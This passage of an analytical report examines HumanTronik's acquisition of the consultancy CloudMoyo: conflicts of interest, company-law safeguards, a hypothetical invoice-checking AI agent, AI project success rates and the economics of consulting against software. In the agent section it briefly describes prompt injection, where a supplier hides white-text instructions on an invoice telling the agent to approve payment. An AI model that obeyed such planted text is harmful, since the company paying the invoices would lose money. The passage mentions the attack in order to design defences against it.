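Darda's current position at Icertis is also uncertain. The Icertis page that listed him as Chief Mentor in June 2026 doesn't mention a board seat. The title may be recent, but much of the page looks old. It still lists Daimler as a customer, although Daimler renamed itself Mercedes-Benz Group in 2022. The difference matters because directors have a legal duty to put the company's interests before their own, while a mentor may have no formal power. Darda probably still owns Icertis shares as a founder, though no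 record of his holding has been found.

CloudMoyo earns part of its income by installing software from Icertis, which calls it a professional services partner. The award CloudMoyo announced in February 2026 suggests the two companies were still working together that year.

A retailer that buys Icertis's software might ask Icertis which consultancy should install it. If Icertis recommends CloudMoyo, HumanTronik and Darda now both profit. If Darda has any influence over such recommendations, other consultancies could reasonably ask Icertis to exclude him from them. Icertis might also be concerned that an AI company now owns one of its installers, since Icertis itself sells AI for contracts. It could ask CloudMoyo to promise not to share what its consultants learn about Icertis's products with HumanTronik's engineers. These precautions are ordinary between business partners, and Icertis may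 already have them in place.

### Which price would have suited Darda

If Darda did own shares in CloudMoyo, it might seem that he would have wanted HumanTronik to pay too much. But he also owns part of HumanTronik, presumably a large part, so he would have borne some of the cost. In a cash deal, each dollar paid above CloudMoyo's true value would have changed his wealth by

*s* − *b* dollars,

where *s* is his share of CloudMoyo and *b* is his share of HumanTronik.

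Suppose CloudMoyo was worth $20 million, and Darda owned 10% of it and 40% of HumanTronik. If HumanTronik had paid $24 million, he would have gained $400,000 as a seller and lost $1.6 million as an owner of HumanTronik, leaving him $1.2 million worse off. If it had paid $16 million, he would have been $1.2 million better off. At that price, a family that owned a quarter of CloudMoyo would have received $1 million less than its shares were worth.

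With these figures, CloudMoyo's other shareholders were the ones who needed protection. If Darda had owned a larger share of CloudMoyo than of HumanTronik, he would have gained from a high price, at the expense of Narang and any outside investors. If he had owned equal shares of both, he would have had nothing to gain from a high or low price. This calculation shows why the size of his holdings matters more than his titles, though it is simplified, because startup investors often hold special shares that entitle them to be paid first.

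Kedia may also have had a conflict of interest, even if he owned no part of HumanTronik beforehand. A chief executive who helps negotiate a sale while discussing his future job with the buyer has a reason not to press too hard for a higher price. This conflict arises in many acquisitions, and boards deal with it by settling the price before the executive discusses pay, or by having someone else negotiate.

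### How companies keep such a deal fair

American company law allows related-party transactions. They can be a good idea, since a founder who knows a business may offer a better price than a stranger who has to guess at its problems. A family selling shares in a private company also can't sell them on a stock exchange, so it may welcome a buyer it knows.

The rules on directors' conflicts of interest depend on where a company is registered. Delaware, where many American startups register, and Washington, where CloudMoyo has its head office, broadly offer three ways to protect a deal from a legal challenge over such a conflict. Directors with no interest in the deal can approve it after learning of the conflict, shareholders with no interest can do the same, or the company can show that the deal was fair. Stricter rules can apply when the person with the conflict also controls the company.

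In practice, someone in Darda's position would first tell both boards what he owned in each company, then stay out of the discussions on at least one side. The remaining directors would negotiate, ideally with their own lawyer and the power to refuse the deal. Small private companies may have no independent directors, which makes shareholder approval more important. If every shareholder agrees after seeing the same information, few people have grounds to complain.

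The directors can also hire an independent valuer, who might find that buyers have paid eight to twelve times annual profit for similar firms. If CloudMoyo earned $2 million a year (an invented figure), it would be worth between $16 million and $24 million, and both prices in the earlier example would look defensible. A valuation can rule out an absurd price, but somebody still has to bargain for the sellers within the range. The valuer's fee shouldn't depend on whether the sale goes ahead.

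Keeping anyone with access to both companies' private figures out of the negotiations is meant to stop one side from using the other's information against it. In 1978 the American conglomerate Signal, which already owned just over half of UOP, offered $21 a share for the rest. Two Signal executives on UOP's board had used UOP's information to work out that anything up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, but they didn't share their study with UOP's other directors. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Signal had not dealt fairly with the remaining shareholders, and a lower court later awarded them an extra $1 a share.

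A poor process doesn't always make a deal unfair. The private software company Trados sold itself for $60 million in 2005, and all of the money went to its managers and the investors with first claim on it, leaving nothing for the ordinary shareholders. In 2013, a Delaware judge found that the board had not followed a fair process, but ruled for the directors because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

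It is unclear whether HumanTronik and CloudMoyo used an independent valuer, or who approved the deal on each side. Private companies generally don't have to publish such details, so their absence from the public record is no sign of wrongdoing. The Bodas family may have had its own valuation. American estates worth more than $15 million must file a federal tax return listing the value of the dead person's assets, which would include any CloudMoyo shares Bodas owned personally.

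Other shareholders in either company may have received a full account of the deal in private. The public might get one if HumanTronik lists on an American stock exchange. Companies that list there have to describe transactions, typically from about the previous three years, that were worth more than $120,000 and in which a director, senior executive or large shareholder had a material interest.

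## How the platform and the consultants are meant to work together

CloudMoyo (2026) wrote in the headline of its September press release that the deal is meant to "combine global enterprise delivery with deep frontier AI expertise for joint customers". Frontier AI means the most capable AI models available at a given time. HumanTronik is to contribute its knowledge of those models and a platform for using them, while CloudMoyo's consultants handle delivery.

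It is unclear who the joint customers are. HumanTronik was less than a year old, so they are probably CloudMoyo's existing customers, to whom HumanTronik would like to sell its platform.

### An invoice-checking agent, step by step

Suppose the food manufacturer that missed its discount on boxes hires the two companies to build an agent that checks suppliers' invoices against their contracts before the manufacturer pays. This example isn't based on a known HumanTronik project. It is unclear how the companies would divide the work, so the division here is inferred from what each sells.

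Someone first has to decide whether the task is worth automating. If the manufacturer receives 20,000 invoices a year and 2% of them overcharge it by an average of $200, the overcharges come to $80,000 a year. An agent that caught nine in ten of them would save $72,000, so a project costing $150,000 would take just over two years to pay for itself, even with no running costs. CloudMoyo's consultants would probably do this calculation. They would have a reason to be optimistic, because a customer who decides against the project won't pay for their time or the platform.

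The agent then needs the contracts, invoices and delivery records. The contract sets a price of $1 a box, but the two sides may have later agreed on $1.04. If that amendment exists only in a purchasing manager's email, the agent will flag every correct invoice as an overcharge. A better language model wouldn't help, because it wouldn't have the amendment either. CloudMoyo would be responsible for finding such documents. It already gathers contracts for Icertis customers and builds data stores on Microsoft Fabric.

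CloudMoyo would also connect the systems, which means solving many small problems. For example, the contract may give a price per box while the supplier bills by the pallet, so someone has to record how many boxes a pallet holds. Connections can also fail unnoticed. If the warehouse system stops sending delivery records after an upgrade, the agent may treat delivered boxes as missing.

Building the agent would be mainly HumanTronik's job. A sensible design would use a language model to read the clauses, which suppliers word in many different ways, and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. The agent would also need protection against prompt injection, in which a language model mistakes text in a document for an instruction from its user. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to approve the bill in white text on an invoice. HumanTronik's engineers would have to make sure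 that nothing in an invoice could give the agent new powers. CloudMoyo has its own framework for building agents, so the two companies may have to choose between overlapping tools.

To test the agent, the manufacturer could run it on last year's invoices, which its clerks have already checked. Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most invoices are correct. Of the 20,000 invoices, 400 overcharge, and the agent finds 360 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 19,600 correct invoices, it raises 196 false alarms, and about 65% of its flags are genuine. At fifteen minutes a flag, the clerks would spend 139 hours a year checking them. If it wrongly flags 5%, it raises 980 false alarms, only 27% of its flags are genuine, and the checking takes 335 hours. HumanTronik could run the test, but it would need the clerks to supply the correct answers, and they will have missed some overcharges.

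The manufacturer also has to limit what the agent can do. It might let the agent hold a payment but not release one or change a supplier's bank details. HumanTronik's platform would presumably enforce these limits, and CloudMoyo's consultants could help managers choose them. In an Icertis survey of more than 1,000 American corporate legal staff, 47% said they would not detect an incorrect or unauthorised AI action until after it had happened, sometimes days or weeks later. Icertis has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for overseeing contracts, but the risk is real. Requiring a clerk to approve every hold would catch mistakes sooner, though the clerk may stop reading them after approving many correct ones in a row.

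CloudMoyo would probably also train the clerks, who need to know how to see the agent's reasons and overrule it. If they don't trust the agent, they may go on checking every invoice by hand, and the manufacturer will pay for the same work twice.

After the launch, suppliers change their invoice layouts and managers sign new contracts. CloudMoyo's managed services staff could repair the connections while HumanTronik maintained the platform. HumanTronik would need to repeat the tests whenever it switched to a newer model, because a model that is better overall may still misread a clause that the old one read correctly.

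Common ownership could help most when something breaks. A false alarm might come from a missing amendment, a faulty connection or the model, and separate suppliers can each blame the other while the customer waits. HumanTronik's engineers could also learn from the consultants which problems keep coming up, and turn a fix for one customer into a feature for all customers. But the customer loses an independent adviser, because CloudMoyo now has a reason to recommend HumanTronik's platform even when another would suit the customer better.

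### How often company AI projects fail

People often say that 95% of company AI projects fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

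The 95% figure comes from data on AI tools made for a specific task, like the invoice agent. According to Challapally and colleagues, 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded.

Critics also objected to the method. Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, so a tool with a modest benefit could count as a failure. People at a few conferences aren't a representative sample of business leaders. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommended the kind of connected, learning agents the project works on.

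A better survey, *Firm Data on AI*, appeared in February 2026. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, choosing the firms to represent each economy. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey measured effects on whole firms, so it can't show how many projects failed. A successful invoice agent that saved $72,000 would hardly register in a large manufacturer's accounts. Models have also improved a great deal since these surveys, but in July Fortune (2026) still reported that many companies struggled to show a return on their AI spending.

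Researchers know more about why projects fail than about how often. James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report. The interviewees most often said that business leaders had misunderstood or badly explained the problem they wanted to solve, though engineers may be too ready to blame their managers. Interviewees also cited a lack of suitable data. Both problems arise early in the invoice project, before anyone has built an agent.

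Marina Goncharova, a Microsoft executive, cited research suggesting that 60% of AI projects risk being abandoned because of poor data, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft launches Cloud and AI Frontier Week*. The research firm Gartner forecast the same figure in 2025, but only for projects that lacked suitable data. If Goncharova was citing that forecast, her figure is weak evidence about AI projects in general.

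Large projects often went wrong before AI, too. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI startup Axiamatic raises $54 million* that McKinsey's research suggests about 70% of major change programmes run late, go over budget or miss their objectives. Rajiv Gupta, co-founder of Axiamatic, which sells software for tracking such programmes, told Lazarus that people lose track of all the meetings and documents, so they notice disagreements late or not at all. The technical skill to connect two databases isn't necessarily enough to prevent that.

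Outside help may improve a project's chances of deployment. Challapally and colleagues found that about 67% of projects with outside partners were deployed, compared with 33% of those that companies built themselves. This is encouraging for HumanTronik, but companies may keep their hardest or most unusual projects in-house, which would make outside partners look better than they are. "Deployed" must also be a weaker standard than "successful" in the report, because these figures imply an overall deployment rate between 33% and 67%, far above the 5% success rate.

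The best evidence that consultants can help comes from an experiment in Indian textile plants that did not involve AI. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of plants five months of free management consulting, and reported in 2013 that it raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Because the plants were chosen at random, the gain can't be explained by better-run firms hiring more consultants. But the consultants advised on basics such as quality control and stock-keeping, and the plants had often lacked both. A large company that already has good records and its own engineers might gain much less. No comparable experiment on AI consultants has been found.

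### Partners that sell rival products

In 2024 CloudMoyo said it would align more closely with its two main partners, Microsoft and Icertis. It has other partners, including the data company Snowflake, but most of its known consulting work involves Microsoft or Icertis software. Both companies now sell AI products that could do some of what HumanTronik's platform is meant to do.

Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. In May 2026 it released Agent 365, which lets companies manage agents and control what they can access. Microsoft sells Agent 365 in a package with Copilot and its security software (Microsoft, 2026). A manufacturer that already had this package might see little reason to pay for a second platform. CloudMoyo's own staff might point this out, since they help customers run agents on Fabric and oversee their use of Copilot (TechIntelPro).

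In May, Icertis (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to build Vera, its AI for contracts, into Microsoft's Copilot, Fabric and Copilot Studio. CloudMoyo's two main partners are combining their AI products, which could leave less room for a third. Icertis also supplies contract software with AI agents inside SAP Ariba, and in April it extended that product to American federal agencies and government contractors (Icertis, 2026). An invoice agent would need much of the same data.

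Other companies also want this business. Former Icertis executives founded Rivvun AI, a Seattle startup whose agents recover money that companies lose between signing a contract and settling the bill. It raised $7.55 million (Dina, 2026, *Rivvun AI raises $7.55M to recover enterprise contract leakage*). In November, Docusign agreed to buy Suplari, which uses AI to analyse companies' spending, and plans to use it to flag purchases that fall outside contract terms (Bishop, 2026, *A rare second exit*). Investors will evidently fund the idea behind the invoice agent, but HumanTronik would still need to give customers a reason to choose its agent over the others.

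CloudMoyo also faces competition for the consulting work. In July 2026 Microsoft announced Frontier Company, a unit with 6,000 staff and a $2.5 billion budget, to help customers put AI to use. This is a form of forward-deployed engineering, in which a technology company sends its engineers to work inside a customer's organisation. CRN's *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* reports that Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce have made similar investments.

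Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, cited sources who described the Microsoft unit as largely a makeover of the company's existing consulting business. It also said it was unclear whether the $2.5 billion was new money, and counted salespeople among the unit's 6,000 people. Even if all 6,000 were engineers and each project needed only five, they could handle only 1,200 projects at a time, so Microsoft would still need other firms for most of its customers.

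Dependence also exposes CloudMoyo to other companies' decisions. In autumn 2026 Microsoft changed its partner incentives and added 5% to the price of annual subscriptions that customers buy through resellers and pay for monthly. A reseller like CloudMoyo has to pass on such an increase or absorb it. Icertis has plenty of alternatives to CloudMoyo. When it gave CloudMoyo an award in 2026, it also honoured Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which are all far larger.

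### What the partners offer in return

Without these partners, HumanTronik might struggle to get a meeting. A large company usually checks a new supplier's finances and security before giving it access to contracts or payments, and a startup a few months old has little to show. CloudMoyo has already passed such checks at several large organisations. It was the first systems integrator to become an Icertis partner, according to CloudMoyo (2026), and its consultants have worked with the contract data that an invoice agent would need.

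Microsoft and Icertis can also bring in customers that CloudMoyo would not find on its own. CloudMoyo advertises its Icertis installation service on Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft promises more visibility there and closer contact with its sales staff to partners that earn its specialisation in advanced AI work. There is no sign yet that CloudMoyo holds that specialisation.

Some of HumanTronik's sales could also benefit its partners. If its platform runs on Azure, Microsoft earns money from the computing even when the customer doesn't choose Copilot. An agent that checks invoices against contracts stored in Icertis's software gives the customer another reason to keep paying for that software. But Icertis could lose business if HumanTronik's agents began to extract and track contract terms themselves, because customers pay Icertis to do that.

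The partnerships are therefore likely to be most useful for introducing CloudMoyo to customers, and least useful when HumanTronik wants to sell something that Microsoft or Icertis also offers. The railways may be an easier place to start, because CloudMoyo sells them its own crew software, knows how they schedule and test their staff, and doesn't need an introduction from either partner.

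## Whether owning a consultancy pays for an AI company

HumanTronik could have reached CloudMoyo's customers by signing a partnership, as Microsoft and Icertis did. By buying the company, it also took on the payroll, the cost of unbilled hours and any remaining profit. Investors pay much less for consultancies than for software companies, so an AI startup needs a good reason to own one.

### Why investors pay more for software

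Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product or service, which for a consultancy is mostly its consultants' pay. In NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), which covers listed American companies, gross margins averaged 71.7% for 309 software companies and 24.3% for 64 computer services companies, the category closest to CloudMoyo's business. Accenture, one of the largest consultancies, had a gross margin of 32% in the quarter to August 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*.

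The gap matters more as a company grows. CloudMoyo needs roughly twice as many consultants to install contract software for twice as many retailers. A software company can sell a finished program to one more customer for little more than the cost of hosting and support. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said in TechCrunch's *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*, "There's very little marginal cost." This is less true of AI software, because each answer from a language model uses computing power, which costs money. HumanTronik's platform may therefore have a lower margin than ordinary software.

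Software companies also get more repeat revenue. If customers renew 90% of a software company's $10 million in subscriptions, it starts the next year with $9 million already sold. A consultancy that finishes $10 million of projects has to find new ones, though it may also have continuing fees from systems it runs for clients.

In January 2026, investors valued US software companies at 11.4 times their annual sales and US computer services companies at 1.5 times, according to NYU Stern's *Revenue Multiples by Sector (US)* (2026). Most of the difference comes from profit. Software companies kept 33 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, what remains after overheads such as sales staff and research, while services companies kept less than 8 cents. Investors paid about $34 for each dollar of operating profit in software and $19 in services. The rest of the difference presumably reflects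 their confidence that software revenue will last and grow.

That confidence weakened soon afterwards. Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006): Software Sell-Off*, reported that shares in the S&P 500's software and services companies had fallen 19% between the start of the year and 17 February. Investors feared that AI would disrupt these companies, though analysts' forecasts of their earnings were at a record high. A fall of that size would reduce the 11.4 figure to about nine, still six times the January figure for services. The averages mostly reflect large listed companies, so they are a poor guide to the value of HumanTronik or CloudMoyo.

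### When AI cuts the hours

AI could narrow the gap by letting a consultancy do the same work with fewer people. Suppose a consultancy has $50 million in revenue and $35 million in direct costs, all for consultants' pay. Its gross profit is $15 million, a margin of 30%. These figures are invented, not estimates for CloudMoyo. If AI tools cut the hours each project needs by 30% and the firm cuts its staff to match, its direct costs fall to $24.5 million.

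If the firm charges fixed prices and doesn't lower them, revenue stays at $50 million and the margin rises to 51%. If it bills by the hour, greater efficiency leaves it with 30% fewer hours to bill. Revenue then falls to $35 million and the margin stays at 30%, so gross profit falls by $4.5 million to $10.5 million.

It could instead keep its staff and sell the freed hours to other clients. Revenue and gross profit would then return to their original levels, and the margin would still be 30% unless the firm could charge a higher hourly rate. If it kept everyone and found no extra work, it would have $35 million in revenue, $35 million in costs and no gross profit.

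Fixed prices look much better, but customers also know that AI saves time, so when a contract is up for renewal they can ask for a discount or invite a bid from a rival with the same tools.

| | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50m | $35m | $15m | 30% |
| Fixed prices, no cut | $50m | $24.5m | $25.5m | 51% |
| Fixed prices, cut by 10% | $45m | $24.5m | $20.5m | 46% |
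| Fixed prices, cut by 20% | $40m | $24.5m | $15.5m | 39% |
| Fixed prices, cut by 30% | $35m | $24.5m | $10.5m | 30% |
| Hourly billing, fewer staff | $35m | $24.5m | $10.5m | 30% |
| Hourly billing, freed hours sold | $50m | $35m | $15m | 30% |

If the firm cut its prices by 21%, it would earn the same $15 million as before AI, even though its margin would rise to 38%. With a larger cut, it would earn less. The firm does best if it keeps its prices and staff and wins more work. If it could find enough customers, the same consultants could complete 43% more projects, bringing in about $71 million in revenue and $36 million in gross profit.

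A 30% saving across all of a consultancy's work is also high. According to Bacudo, the consultancy Spaulding Ridge said an AI agent had cut the drafting of one kind of design document from about 80 hours to under 20. That would save about 6% of the hours on a 1,000-hour project. The example also leaves out the cost of the AI tools, though part of that cost would stay within the group if the consultancy used its owner's platform.

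Accenture's results so far are nothing like the 51% case. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said on 1 October that AI was "now embedded across all of our work", and quarterly revenue rose 6% to $18.7 billion, according to *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026). But its gross margin was only 0.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Verdict reported that it had risen from 32.9% to 33.1% in the first quarter of the same financial year. Accenture may have passed its savings on to clients, or spent them on training and higher pay. It's also possible that its margin would have fallen without AI.

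### What other buyers have done

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a deployment business in May 2026, a week apart. OpenAI started the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from investors to expand the business and buy other firms (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI kept majority control. The investors valued the new company at $10 billion before their investment, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

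The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* reported that OpenAI guaranteed the private equity investors a return of 17.5% a year for five years. Axios reported that the deal also caps their profits. If the return compounds, each $1 billion invested has to grow to about $2.2 billion in five years. An investment with a guaranteed return resembles a loan, so the $14 billion valuation is weak evidence of what a deployment business is worth. The private equity firms also agreed to give OpenAI access to the companies they own as potential customers.

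Two of Narang's former employers, B Capital and Warburg Pincus, are among the investors. Narang left B Capital the year before, and the two firms' investment has no known connection to HumanTronik.

The Deployment Company's first purchase was Tomoro, a British consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro started in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI and had increased its monthly revenue tenfold in a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just acquired the consulting firm it was born alongside*. That growth came before the purchase and probably from a small base. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, in a deal that would bring its total number of embedded engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The Deployment Company didn't disclose the terms, and no price has been found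 for Tomoro either.

Anthropic founded a separate company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to help mid-sized businesses use Anthropic's model, Claude. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman are each putting in around $300 million of the roughly $1.5 billion in funding, and Goldman Sachs $150 million. The company's first purchase was Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that Blackstone had already used across the companies it owns (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both laboratories' ventures therefore started with a consultancy that someone on the buying side knew well, as Darda knew CloudMoyo. Neither venture appears to have published profits or results for its customers.

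Other investors buy ordinary service firms to automate them. General Catalyst led a $74 million investment in Titan, a startup that then bought RFA, a New York firm that runs computer systems for more than 400 financial clients. Titan is looking for more firms where AI can automate up to 30% of the work, according to InforCapital. It plans to spend on AI tools first, whereas many private equity buyers start by cutting costs. The price of RFA isn't known, nor is the share of its work that Titan has automated so far.

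General Catalyst says the companies it backs aim to double their profit margins, often to 30–40%. It also cites results from its portfolio, though it has an interest in promoting its own investments. The average computer services company in Damodaran's data would reach an operating margin of only about 15% by doubling its current one. To reach 30% that way, a company would already have to be unusually profitable.

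Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of the venture firm Thrive Capital, uses a similar approach with accounting firms and other service businesses. Hornstein reported in *SoftBank, Altimeter, D1 to Invest in Thrive Holdings’ $2 Billion Financing* that investors including SoftBank planned to join its $2 billion financing.

In August 2026 the Indian company Capital Numbers bought Epitome Cloud, a small New Jersey consultancy, for 400 million rupees (roughly $4.2 million). Among these deals, this is the only price for a whole consultancy. Epitome installs Salesforce and contract software, including products from Icertis's competitors Conga and Agiloft, according to Business Standard's *Capital Numbers Infotech acquires New-Jersey based Epitome Cloud Inc* (2026). Capital Numbers' announcement didn't include Epitome's revenue, profit or headcount, so the deal can't be used to estimate CloudMoyo's price.

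### What HumanTronik gains by owning CloudMoyo

Access to CloudMoyo's customers is probably the best reason for the purchase. Some investors buy established companies because selling to their industries takes so long, according to Contrary Research, and startups selling to large organisations face the same delay. CloudMoyo's customers have already approved it as a supplier. But a retailer that hired CloudMoyo to install contract software has no obligation to buy an AI platform, and HumanTronik could have paid CloudMoyo a commission for introductions instead. Buying the company does prevent a competitor from buying it, which is a greater risk now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures are looking to buy consultancies.

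CloudMoyo may also provide income while HumanTronik develops its product. At the average operating margin for computer services, a consultancy with $50 million in revenue would earn about $3.8 million a year before tax. That could pay for a small engineering team, but would cover very little of the cost of training a large language model. The income is also unreliable, because a consultancy has to keep paying its staff when projects are delayed.

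Experienced staff are hard to find. Job postings for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to Indeed data cited in *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026). The job title was uncommon before then, so the percentage probably exaggerates the shortage. CloudMoyo's consultants have mostly worked with Microsoft and Icertis software, and some would need training to build AI agents.

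Hang Ten Systems, an AI services startup founded by former Infosys chief executive Vishal Sikka, is hiring its own team instead of buying a consultancy. It raised $32 million for this in June 2026, according to VCCircle's *Hang Ten Systems, SuperLiving, Zave raise early-stage funding* (2026). Hiring lets a company choose people with exactly the skills it needs, but it takes longer, and the new team has no shared experience or customers unless the founder brings them, as Sikka may have done.

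HumanTronik's engineers can also draw on what the consultants know about customers' everyday problems. They probably can't use the customers' contracts and invoices, because consulting agreements usually restrict what a firm can do with confidential data. Most of what they can use is knowledge the consultants haven't written down, so HumanTronik loses it if the consultants leave.

### What ownership could cost

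CloudMoyo would make HumanTronik look much less profitable to investors. Suppose the platform brought in $10 million a year at the average gross margin for software, and the consultancy brought in $50 million at the average for computer services. The combined gross margin would be 32%, about the same as Accenture's. HumanTronik could report the two businesses separately, but investors would still ask whether customers would buy the platform without the consultants.

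Defenders of the model argue that the consulting is temporary, because engineers solve the early problems by hand and the company then turns their solutions into standard products. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, considers this the best case for software-like profits but warns buyers not to pay as if the shift to products had already happened. He argues that if every serious project keeps needing engineers on site, AI is closer to a services business built around some software.

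Even Icertis, a successful software company, may now see a reason to sell services. It split off CloudMoyo in 2015 to focus on contract software. Ten years later it planned to sell AI agents, applications and consulting together and charge by results, according to a machine-written summary, Particle.news' *Icertis Names Anand Subbaraman CEO in Move to AI-Powered Services*.

Owning a consultancy also takes up managers' time. HumanTronik's founders now have to think about late projects and unbilled hours while they build a new product. Kedia, who has run CloudMoyo since 2015, can handle most of this. OpenAI made its Deployment Company a standalone unit partly so that it could work at its own pace, but HumanTronik is much smaller, and its few engineers may have to stop work on the platform to fix an important customer's problem.

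Staff can also leave. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business has announced a $1 billion organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, and it could hire some of them from consultancies such as CloudMoyo. Buyers often try to keep important employees by offering them shares that they receive only if they stay for several years. Shares in a growing startup can be attractive, but they are worth little to someone who doubts that it will succeed. It is unclear whether HumanTronik has offered such shares to CloudMoyo's staff.

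Rival platforms may also stop sending work to a consultancy that a competitor owns. Fractional AI was to end its 11-month partnership with OpenAI when Anthropic's venture bought it, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). A similar break would be far more damaging for CloudMoyo, which depends on Microsoft and Icertis.

Other consultancies have been more relaxed. KPMG signed an alliance with Anthropic on 19 May, two weeks after Anthropic announced a venture that *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented as a challenge to consulting firms. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), consulting firms already led the introduction of Claude at the world's largest companies, and Anthropic was still investing in those partnerships.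 Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company, although it may take some of their work. These firms have a strong reason to cooperate because their clients already want Claude and ChatGPT, whereas few clients are likely to ask for HumanTronik by name yet.

A modest loss of referrals might still be worth accepting. At the average margin for computer services, losing $5 million of consulting work would cost CloudMoyo about $1.2 million in gross profit. HumanTronik could earn that back from about $1.7 million in platform sales at the average software margin, if CloudMoyo's customers want the platform.
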